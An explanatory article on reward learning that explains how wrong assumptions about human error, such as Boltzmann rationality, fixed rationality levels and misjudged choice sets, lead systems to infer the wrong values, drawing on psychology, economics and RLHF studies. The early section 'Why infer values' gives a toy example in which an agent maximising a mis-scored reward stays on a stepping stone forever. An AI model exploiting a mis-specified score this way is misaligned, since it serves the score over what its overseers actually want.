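# How wrong models of human error distort the values inferred from people's answers

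## How can a person's values be inferred from their answers?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what they choose, say and do. The system learns a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a numerical score for how much the person values it. A robot or language model can then act to score well. Because people make mistakes, the system also needs an error model (sometimes called a behavioural model or human model), which is the assumed probability of each answer or choice given a reward function. No error model in use describes real people exactly, and a system with a false one can infer the wrong values even from an accurate record of what someone said.

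### Why infer values at all

Instead of inferring a reward function, one can try to write it down, which works in chess. *Reward Learning*, Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes (2025), assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to everything else. Protecting the queen needs no score of its own, because it matters only insofar as it helps to win. Most tasks are harder to specify. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) mentions a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always be polite. It is extremely hard to write a score for either that a system could never maximise in a way nobody intended.

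Small errors in a hand-written score can also lead to very bad behavior. Van Roy's toy example has an ordinary state, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per visit, and a large prize beyond the stepping stone. After each prize, the system has to wait a long time in the ordinary state. Suppose the designer scores the stepping stone at a twentieth of the prize because good things tend to follow it. If the prize is large and the wait long enough, the best policy under this score is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Inferring the reward doesn't rule out the same fault, as Van Roy also points out, but it means the designer doesn't have to foresee everything.

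Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on rewards inferred from people's comparisons of outputs, grew out of this difficulty. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as primarily a method for problems that are hard to specify. It became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers now also write values down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and it also mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". A written document doesn't provide a score for each reply, so a person or another model still has to judge which of two replies fits it better.

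### What counts as an answer

The simplest kind of answer is a comparison, in which a person sees two outputs and picks one. On the graded scales that Lambert describes, the person also marks in five or eight steps how much better one output is than the other. Some developers reduce this mark to a plain A or B before they fit a reward function to it.

People also reveal what they want without answering any question. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all such behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less well by their own standards. Someone who demonstrates a route to a robot has chosen it over every other route she could have shown. When she gives an order such as "Do not go over the water", she chooses it from the things she might have said, and the robot translates it into the paths that comply. When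 she gives a thumbs up or down, she compares what the robot did with what she expected it to do. If she switches the robot off, she has chosen to have it stop immediately rather than do what it was about to do.

A person's choice set is the options she thought she was choosing among. In a comparison, the system knows the choice set because it supplied the options. In a demonstration it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences. Their scheme is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching off, so "answer" can refer to any of these.

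### From an answer to a belief about values

The cleanest way to reason from an answer to a reward function is Bayes' rule. The system starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function R before the answer comes in. For each R it then needs the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would give this answer. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each R in the light of the answer:

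P(R | answer) = P(answer | R) × P(R) / P(answer)

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces its earliest Bayesian formulation to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. In that formulation, behaviour comes from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A person with different values would follow a different policy, and the likelihood of her behaviour under a reward function R is the probability that the policy for R assigns to it.

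The likelihood is the error model, because it is the only part of Bayes' rule where an assumption about human mistakes can enter. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a different model of the person results in a different likelihood function; the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Suppose an agent has to pick A or B on a woman's behalf and can ask her one question first. It considers two equally likely hypotheses: that she values A over B by 1, or B over A by 1. She answers "A". How much should her answer change the agent's probabilities?

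It depends on how often she gets such questions wrong. A common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, on which she answers "A" with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

a logistic form for which there are several derivations. The number β is her rationality level, or how consistently she picks the better option: at 0 she answers at random, and at infinity she is never wrong.

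| Assumed β | Chance of "A" if she prefers A | Chance of "A" if she prefers B | Odds for A after the answer | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The odds are the second column divided by the third, which equals exp(β). The woman and her answer are the same in every row, so the conclusion changes only because the assumed error does.

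The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent starts out thinking B is four times as likely as A to be her favourite. After the same answer, "A", an agent that assumes β = 1 gives A a probability of 40 per cent and still favours B, while one that assumes β = 3 gives A 83 per cent and switches to A.

### Noise, bias and misspecification

One answer is weak evidence, and whether asking more questions helps depends on the kind of error. Noise is error that averages out over many answers. If the woman prefers A and her true β is 1, she will say "B" about 27 times in a hundred and "A" about 73 times, so over many answers the majority will reflect her preference.

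Averaging many people's answers can correct a lot of their errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by simulated experts, each with independently drawn false beliefs about an invented world. With 100 experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right, the model still completed more than 80 per cent of the test statements correctly, as long as it always gave its most likely answer. This worked because the experts were wrong in different ways. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues note, and a majority vote doesn't correct those.

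Bias is error that pushes answers in a consistent direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would infer that she underestimated the work, as people tend to, rather than that she likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. But a system that treats her lateness as noise cannot tell whether she underestimated the time and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

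Bias can also make an agent more confident in a wrong conclusion as it collects more data. If the woman choosing between A and B prefers B by 1, but tends to favour whichever option comes first, and the agent always lists A first, she might answer "A" 60 times out of 100. An agent with β = 1 multiplies its odds that she prefers A by about 2.7 for every "A" and divides them by the same amount for every "B". After 100 answers, it puts the odds that she prefers A at about 485 million to 1.

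The agent's model here is misspecified because its two hypotheses predict that the woman will say "A" 73 or 27 per cent of the time, and she says it 60 per cent of the time. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise. It is useful to also count a model as misspecified if it fixes a parameter at the wrong value, such as a β of 1 for someone whose β is 3.

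If the agent estimates β instead of holding it fixed, it can fit her answers exactly, with a β of about 0.4 and a preference for A, but she actually prefers B. Only swapping the order of the options would reveal the mistake. If her habit adds the same amount to whichever option comes first, she would then choose B about 92 per cent of the time, while the fitted model predicts 40 per cent.

Steinhardt distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification. In his example, a straight line is fitted to a curve, and the best line depends on which part of the curve the data came from, however many points there are. The problem is worse when inferring values, because nobody observes them directly. A variable labelled "utility function" may predict choices well without corresponding to anything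 the person cares about.

The false assumption can be about what a person knows, as well as about carelessness or bad judgement. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who travels to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A system that assumes she knew this would infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk, when she actually wanted a drink.

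According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use one of three standard models, all of which essentially assume that the person acts optimally, give or take some noise. They expect that no behavioural model will be completely free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. On that view, the practical question is how much harm a given misspecification does.

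### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the error model would still matter however rich the record of a person's behaviour was.

Christiano assumed unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table is her complete policy, so nothing about her behaviour is left to predict. The "easy" problem is to extract from the table any reasonable approximation of what she wants, and Christiano considered even that wide open.

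Inferring values is difficult because machine learning ordinarily treats a more accurate model of a person as a better one. A perfectly accurate model reproduces everything she does, including her mistakes, and so takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". For example, a system with the full table of a weak chess player's moves can lose exactly as she does. To play better on her behalf, it has to assume that she wanted to win and that giving away her queen was a blunder rather than her goal. The error model specifies which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot select the error model, because a model that misidentifies her mistakes may predict every move just as well, as later impossibility results made precise.

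Models trained to imitate people can outperform them, but most of the gain depends on an assumption about human error. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that this can happen even with a single source. If an expert answers correctly some of the time and randomly otherwise, a model trained on her answers will beat her, provided it favours the answer it finds most likely strongly enough. Favouring that answer assumes an error model in which her mistakes are spread across different answers and the one she gives most often is correct. When Abreu and colleagues instead let their model answer in proportion to its learned probabilities, as faithful imitation requires, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

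They also describe a gain that fits Christiano's argument less well. If people write mostly about what they know, a faithful imitator of the whole group can draw on cryptographers for cryptography and lawyers for law, and so outperform any one of them. "No farther" therefore holds for one person's lookup table but is too strong for a crowd. This exception probably matters less for inferring values than it does for facts, because there may be no specialist who knows better than a particular woman what she wants.

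Christiano thought the approach can work in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. In those cases, he thought describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is unlikely to be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour, and cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question is not well defined. The error models he found in the IRL literature were much simpler, such as Gaussian noise in the observations or random choices weighted towards better actions.

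## What do the standard models of human error assume?

Most error models in reward learning belong to a family that psychologists began developing in the 1920s to measure things like handwriting quality. The best-known member is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The Bradley–Terry model is the same assumption applied to two options.

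### From handwriting to reward functions

Someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions doesn't always prefer the same one. To explain this, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical level, and that the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version of his theory, the impressions vary independently, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and vary by the same amount for every specimen. The share of judgements that favour specimen A over specimen B then shows how far apart their typical levels are. If the observer picks A 84 per cent of the time, A's typical level is about 1.4 standard deviations above B's. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

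In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each option a positive score v and set the chance that A beats B at v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this rule in 1929 to rank chess players. Then in 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached a general version without assuming anything about impressions. He required only that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If they do, then every option has a score such that, for any choice set S,

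P(i from S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over every j in S)

Writing v(i) as exp(β × value of i) turns this into Boltzmann rationality.

Economists took up these models to study decisions such as which occupation to enter or where to shop. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that the mathematics can describe either one person whose preferences fluctuate from one choice to the next or a population of people with different but fixed tastes, each of whom chooses perfectly. In the second interpretation, the random term isn't error. Both interpretations predict the same sales, so an economist forecasting bicycle sales doesn't have to decide between them. But a system acting on someone's behalf does, because it should correct that person's mistakes and respect their tastes.

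Early work on IRL assumed that people behave optimally. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), several groups with different motivations soon converged on the Boltzmann form. They included Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, whose method is known as maximum-entropy IRL. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined the two-option version, the Bradley–Terry model, with a neural network as the reward function. RLHF developers commonly fit their reward models in the same way, adjusting the network to maximise the Bradley–Terry probability of people's actual choices.

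### Deriving the logistic form from noise

Luce's formula follows from Thurstone's account if the noise has a particular shape. Suppose that option i has a true value r(i), but the person perceives it as r(i) + X(i)/β. The X(i) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

She picks the option that looks best to her. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley, that her choices then follow Luce's formula:

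1. Multiplying every perceived value by β doesn't change which is the largest, so she picks the option with the largest β r(i) + X(i).
2. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential one, which is the waiting time for an event that happens at random once per unit of time on average. Write X(i) = −log Y(i) and v(i) = exp(β r(i)). Then β r(i) + X(i) = log(v(i) / Y(i)), so she picks the option with the smallest Y(i) / v(i).
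3. Y(i) / v(i) is the waiting time for an event that happens at rate v(i). Her choice is therefore like a race between alarm clocks that go off at random, some at higher rates than others. The chance that clock i rings first is the integral over all times t of v(i) exp(−v(i) t), the density for clock i ringing at t, multiplied by exp(−v(j) t) for every other clock j, the chance that it is still silent. This comes to v(i) / (sum of all the v's).

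With two options, dividing top and bottom by v(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))), the logistic form. In the derivation, the noise in each perceived value has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a more rational person, with a higher β, perceives values with less noise.

It is hard to tell from comparisons whether the noise is Gumbel. As Yellott recounts, Luce found that normal noise leads to almost the same predictions for pairs. For example, if someone prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, they should prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time with Gumbel noise and 89 per cent with normal noise. The difference between the two matters more for blatant mistakes. If two options are four such steps apart, the chance of picking the worse one is 1.8 per cent with Gumbel noise and 0.7 per cent with normal noise. Yellott also proved that some other distributions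 match the Bradley–Terry model exactly for pairs, but that Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that still does so when people also choose among three options.

### Deriving it from ignorance

Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are on average worse than the best option by some amount ε. Many probability distributions fit this description. By the principle of maximum entropy, we should use the most spread-out one, because any other would assume information we don't have.

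So we maximise the entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), while requiring that the probabilities sum to 1 and that the average reward falls short of the maximum by ε. With β as the multiplier on the reward constraint and λ as the multiplier on the sum, setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(i) − 1 + β r(i) + λ = 0, and so p(i) is proportional to exp(β r(i))

A smaller average shortfall means a larger β. For two options that differ in value by 1, the average shortfall is 0.27 when β is 1 and 0.05 when β is 3.

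This is a good argument for using the Boltzmann form when one knows nothing else about a person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Someone who knows that a woman favours whichever option comes first should add that as a constraint, which would give a different distribution. The argument also doesn't imply that β is the same for every question. If she still loses 0.27 on average when the options differ by 10, her β for that question is 0.36 rather than 1.

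### Behaviour that unfolds over time

An action can also change what the person is able to do later. IRL researchers therefore work with Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define the three usual models of a person's policy π:

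- Optimality: she only takes actions that maximise Q*(s, a).
- Boltzmann rationality: π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)).
- Maximal causal entropy: π maximises the expected sum over time of γ^t × (R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t))), where H is the entropy of her choice in that situation and α is the weight on it.

The policy with maximal causal entropy also has a Boltzmann form, with β = 1/α, but it replaces Q* with a "soft" Q-value. In a soft Q-value, the value of reaching a situation s is

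V(s) = (1/β) × log of the sum over actions a of exp(β Q(s, a))

This bonus is higher when more good actions are available. The ordinary Boltzmann model lacks it, and oddly assumes that a person who errs now values her actions as though she will never err again.

Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy both describe someone noisily pursuing the same rewards, but mistaking one for the other can make a system infer a preference that the person doesn't have. Suppose a person chooses between two doors. Behind the left one is a prize worth 1, and behind the right one are three prizes worth 1 each, of which she may take one. Q* is 1 for both doors, so a Boltzmann-rational person opens each half the time. Under maximal causal entropy with β = 1, the right door has a value of 1 + log 3, and she opens it three times out of four. If she behaves this way and the system assumes Boltzmann rationality,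 it will infer that the prizes on the right are better by about 1.1, although all four are equally good.

### Every kind of answer as a choice

Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann form for every kind of answer in their scheme. If C is the choice set and c is what she chose, then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C)

Here ψ is a "grounding function", which translates each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. It is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a shove or a button press. When an option stands for several possible paths, the formula uses their average reward.

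| Answer | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | That path |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have shown | That path |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point she pushed it to |
| Stop command | Pressing stop, or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or finishing the planned path |

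The entries in the table are modelling decisions, and other researchers make them differently. In Jeon's model, pressing stop is evidence only that she preferred stopping to letting the robot finish. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the moments at which she could have stopped the robot, so it is also evidence that she preferred this moment to every earlier and later one. They also differ from Jeon in modelling demonstrations as a series of actions chosen with soft Q-values, because nobody can pick a whole path in advance when chance affects what happens next.

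A system can infer what a person wants more accurately if it considers the choice set, which here means everything she could have said. Suppose a woman tells a robot, "Do not go into the water". The robot would obey by standing still, but if she had wanted that, she would probably have said so. A system that compares her sentence with the alternatives needs no special rule to infer that she probably wants something else.

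### Why researchers use it

The Boltzmann model has several advantages over the alternatives. If a person slips once, a model that assumes strict optimality gives the true reward function a likelihood of zero, which no later evidence can raise, while the Boltzmann model only makes it less probable. The Boltzmann formula is also easy to compute. Normal noise that is correlated between options is more realistic, but in 1976 McFadden considered it impractical for standard estimation with more than four options. Finally, the Boltzmann model has only one parameter to set, which helps when data are scarce.

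The common form also makes it simple to combine different kinds of answer, because their likelihoods can be multiplied. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate reward functions and narrowed them down using one comparison, one improved path, and a hand-written reward that worked in two training environments. All the remaining candidates produced the right motion in those environments and in two new ones. But they treated this feedback as error-free, so the example shows how well the evidence combines, not how well the model works when people make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can help even when people's errors are systematic.

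### What the model commits its user to

Breitmoser (2021) shows in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* when choices between options with several numerical attributes follow the Boltzmann form, which economists call conditional logit. If every option has some chance of being chosen, four conditions are necessary and sufficient: independence of irrelevant alternatives (Luce's requirement about odds), translation invariance, presentation independence and context independence. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes all four, and learning from a series of answers requires further assumptions.

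The standard models assume, among other things, that error depends only on differences in value. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person mixes up options worth 0 and 1 exactly as often as options worth 100 and 101, however difficult either pair is to judge. Thurstone didn't believe this held in general. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* allows some specimens to be more ambiguous than others, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three increasingly ambiguous specimens, A, B and C. Observers prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B 71 per cent of the time, although the second gap in value is 50 per cent larger than the first. A Boltzmann model fitted to these judgements would assign the two gaps the same size. Similarly, a reward model could understate differences between long proofs relative to those between short jokes, just because proofs are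 harder to judge.

Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that errors are independent across answers, given the person's values. Suppose the woman choosing between A and B answers "A" ten times because of a single misreading of the question. With β = 1 and a difference in value of 1, the agent's odds for A rise to about 22,000 to 1, even though the last nine answers provide no further evidence about her values.

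The system also needs the correct choice set. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Finally, many applications assume that the same β applies to every answer. The formula doesn't require this, and Jeon and colleagues write their combined likelihood with a separate β for each answer. Ghosal and colleagues report that researchers have often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used a single value for every kind of feedback. But picking the better of two paths may be much easier than demonstrating a good one with a joystick, so the two tasks may need different values of β.

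### The red bus and the blue bus

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted the most criticism. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, so the two options have equal scores in Luce's formula. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. It gets the same score, so the formula gives each option a probability of 1/3, and her predicted chance of taking a bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3. One would expect her to still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

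The formula predicts 1/3 each even if the new bus offers her nothing new. That prediction could be reasonable if the extra bus shortened the wait or freed up seats, as Betancourt (2026) notes in *Discrete Choice Modeling*.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, a year after Luce published his axiom. McFadden illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles, and says the fault affects any model that uses only the average value of each option and leaves out how similar the options are. Changing the shape of the noise therefore doesn't help. With independent normal noise of equal size, the car and the two buses would still get 1/3 each, by symmetry. The model leaves out the correlation between the commuter's errors about the two buses. If she overrates the red bus this morning because she has forgotten how crowded it gets, she will overrate the blue one too.

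Luce's formula handles copied options correctly when every option has the same number of copies. In Yellott's example, one person chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and another chooses one drink from several identical cups of each. Both should have the same probability of choosing coffee, and under Luce's formula they do. Among models with independent noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The formula gives the wrong probabilities when some options have more near-copies than others.

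Economists have developed models that allow for this. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, groups similar options and estimates from data how strongly their errors are correlated. The model gives each option a probability of 1/3 if the two buses' errors are independent, and approaches 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus as those errors become perfectly correlated. Hausman and Wise (1978) proposed another model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* because they found the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They acknowledged that logit's computational simplicity made it extremely attractive.

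Demonstrations are more exposed to this problem than RLHF comparisons with only two options, because the choice set contains every path the person might have taken, and many of those are nearly identical. Suppose a robot's options are nine almost indistinguishable routes across a lawn and one along the road. If the person doesn't care which way she goes, the model predicts that she will cross the lawn 90 per cent of the time. If she uses the road half the time, a system with β = 1 will conclude that she values the road more by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). Splitting the lawn into more routes would make this false preference stronger.

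### Careless or indifferent?

Even if all these assumptions held, a person's choices would not reveal β. The formula always multiplies β by a value, so doubling all the person's values and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* states that only the products are identified. A woman who chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time may value A more by 1 and have a β of 1. She may also value A more by 10 and be very careless, with a β of 0.1, or value A only slightly more and be very careful, with a high β.

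Researchers commonly deal with this by setting β to 1, which fixes the unit of value. This is harmless for one person answering one kind of question, because multiplying all her values by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best for her. But it matters when her values have to be weighed against something else. Say two people are sharing dinner. One chooses pasta over curry 95 per cent of the time, and the other chooses curry over pasta 73 per cent of the time. With a β of 1 for both, pasta wins, because the first person's preference has a strength of 3 and the second person's a strength of 1. But if the second person is careless, with a β of 0.2, their preference has a strength of 5 and curry should win.

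Ghosal and colleagues measured β, rather than assuming it, by having people answer according to a reward function the researchers already knew. The known function supplies the missing scale, as long as people are as careful with someone else's goals as with their own.

The answers don't even show whether β is positive. Someone with a β of −1 who values B over A by 1 tends to pick the option she values less, so she makes the same choices as someone with a β of 1 who values A over B by 1. Users of the model rule out negative values by assuming that β is positive, but no number of choices could confirm this assumption about people.

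## How do people's answers depart from these models?

Experiments contradict most of the assumptions in the standard models. How much a violation matters depends largely on whether it adds noise or bias, because more answers can average out noise but not bias.

### A decoy can change the choice between two options

In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, demonstrated it with gambles. When people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33, 21 per cent took the $33 gamble. Another group was also offered a 28 per cent chance of $30, which is obviously worse than the same chance of $33. Hardly anyone chose this decoy, but the share who took the $33 gamble rose to 37 per cent.

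This is harder to explain than the red bus and the blue bus, because correlated errors can't produce it. Suppose a person forms an impression of each gamble, however noisy or correlated those impressions are, and takes the one that looks best. Whenever the $33 gamble looks better than both alternatives, it also looks better than the safe gamble alone. Adding the decoy therefore can't raise the $33 gamble's share unless it changes how good that gamble looks.

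The decoy effect is a bias, because anyone who knows where the decoy is can predict which way choices will move. It would average out only if every option had a decoy equally often.

Researchers dispute how widely the effect occurs. When Frederick and colleagues showed the same chances as shaded areas on a wheel instead of numbers, the decoy made no difference (34 per cent against 35). They also ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks to taste and hotel rooms shown in photographs, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, adding a decoy called "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two brands of bottled water cut the share of the brand it was meant to help from 70 to 52 per cent, although only 2 per cent chose the decoy. Frederick and colleagues concluded that the effect may occur only when options are described entirely by numbers. *Preferential attraction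 effects with visual stimuli* (2023) lists their paper among three that have raised doubts about the scope of an effect that once seemed large and replicable.

If they are right, the attraction effect is probably a minor problem for RLHF. Labellers read prose rather than tables of numbers, and when they compare two replies there is no third option to act as a decoy. The effect would be a bigger concern for a shopping assistant that learns from choices among products listed by price and star rating.

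### Choosing and pricing can give opposite rankings

People may also rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite such preference reversals in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked rather than retrieve one they already had.

In the classic experiment, from 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of a series of pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One pair set a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 (and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1) against a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 (and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2). Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Every time they had chosen the safer bet in a pair, 127 of the students put a higher price on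 the riskier one.

Noise would cause reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was rare, so the pattern is a bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the chance of losing.

Reversals are a problem for any scheme that combines different kinds of answer by multiplying their likelihoods, because it assumes that the same values lie behind all of them. A system would infer that these students valued the safer bet more if it learned only from their choices, and the opposite if it learned only from their prices, and the answers alone don't show which is the mistake.

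### People judge decisions as well as rewards

In reward learning for robots and games, a person often watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers usually assume that her choice depends on each clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that it depends instead on regret, or how far the clip falls short of the best available course. If actions have predictable results, then

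regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the total reward from acting optimally from situation s onwards. Both proposals use the Boltzmann form, so they disagree only about which quantity goes into it.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

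Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid for money. They gained $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs for road surfaces and roadblocks and small gains for coins. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They fitted a scale (equivalent to β) for each model and measured how well it predicted answers it had not been fitted to:

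| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because subjects could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

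The experiment is informative because Knox and colleagues told the subjects what the rewards were, so nobody had to guess what the subjects were trying to achieve. They also deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which should count against a model that assumes people can recognise it. However, the experiment covered only one task, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or a different interface could lead people to judge by outcomes instead.

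If people judge by regret and a system assumes partial return, the mismatch acts as a bias. People will consistently favour clips that end somewhere promising, and the system will credit the steps in those clips with reward they don't have. The distinction may matter less for language models, because the predominant method of fine-tuning them with human feedback can be derived from either assumption, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

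### How far labellers agree

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, their labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If they all had the same values and every comparison was equally hard, each of them must have picked the better reply about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. But careful labellers who wanted different things could produce the same figure, so an agreement rate alone doesn't separate error from differences in taste.

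Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in text from language models. They measured agreement with AC1, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.94 for whether the model had refused a reasonable request to 0.64 for whether it had made a factual error. Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check. A single β for all comparisons doesn't account for this difference.

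Comparing one person's answers to the same question rules out differences in taste between people. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated replies from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in a fifth of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases.

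Most of this looks like noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. This is suggestive, but raters' consistency isn't independent of how harmful they judge requests to be. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the correlation may come from the scale rather than from careless people being lenient.

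Developers can raise agreement among raters without making the labels more accurate. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) compares RLHF with survey research and concludes that it falls short of that field's standards, including those for which population the raters represent and whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. Developers tell raters how to interpret "good" behaviour, and then filter out or collapse their disagreements. This makes the labels look less noisy, but a mistake in the instructions will bias every rater in the same direction. Hosking and colleagues observed a mild version of this effect. People who had first checked a reply for a list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

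It is hard to say how large these problems are in the data behind commercial models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

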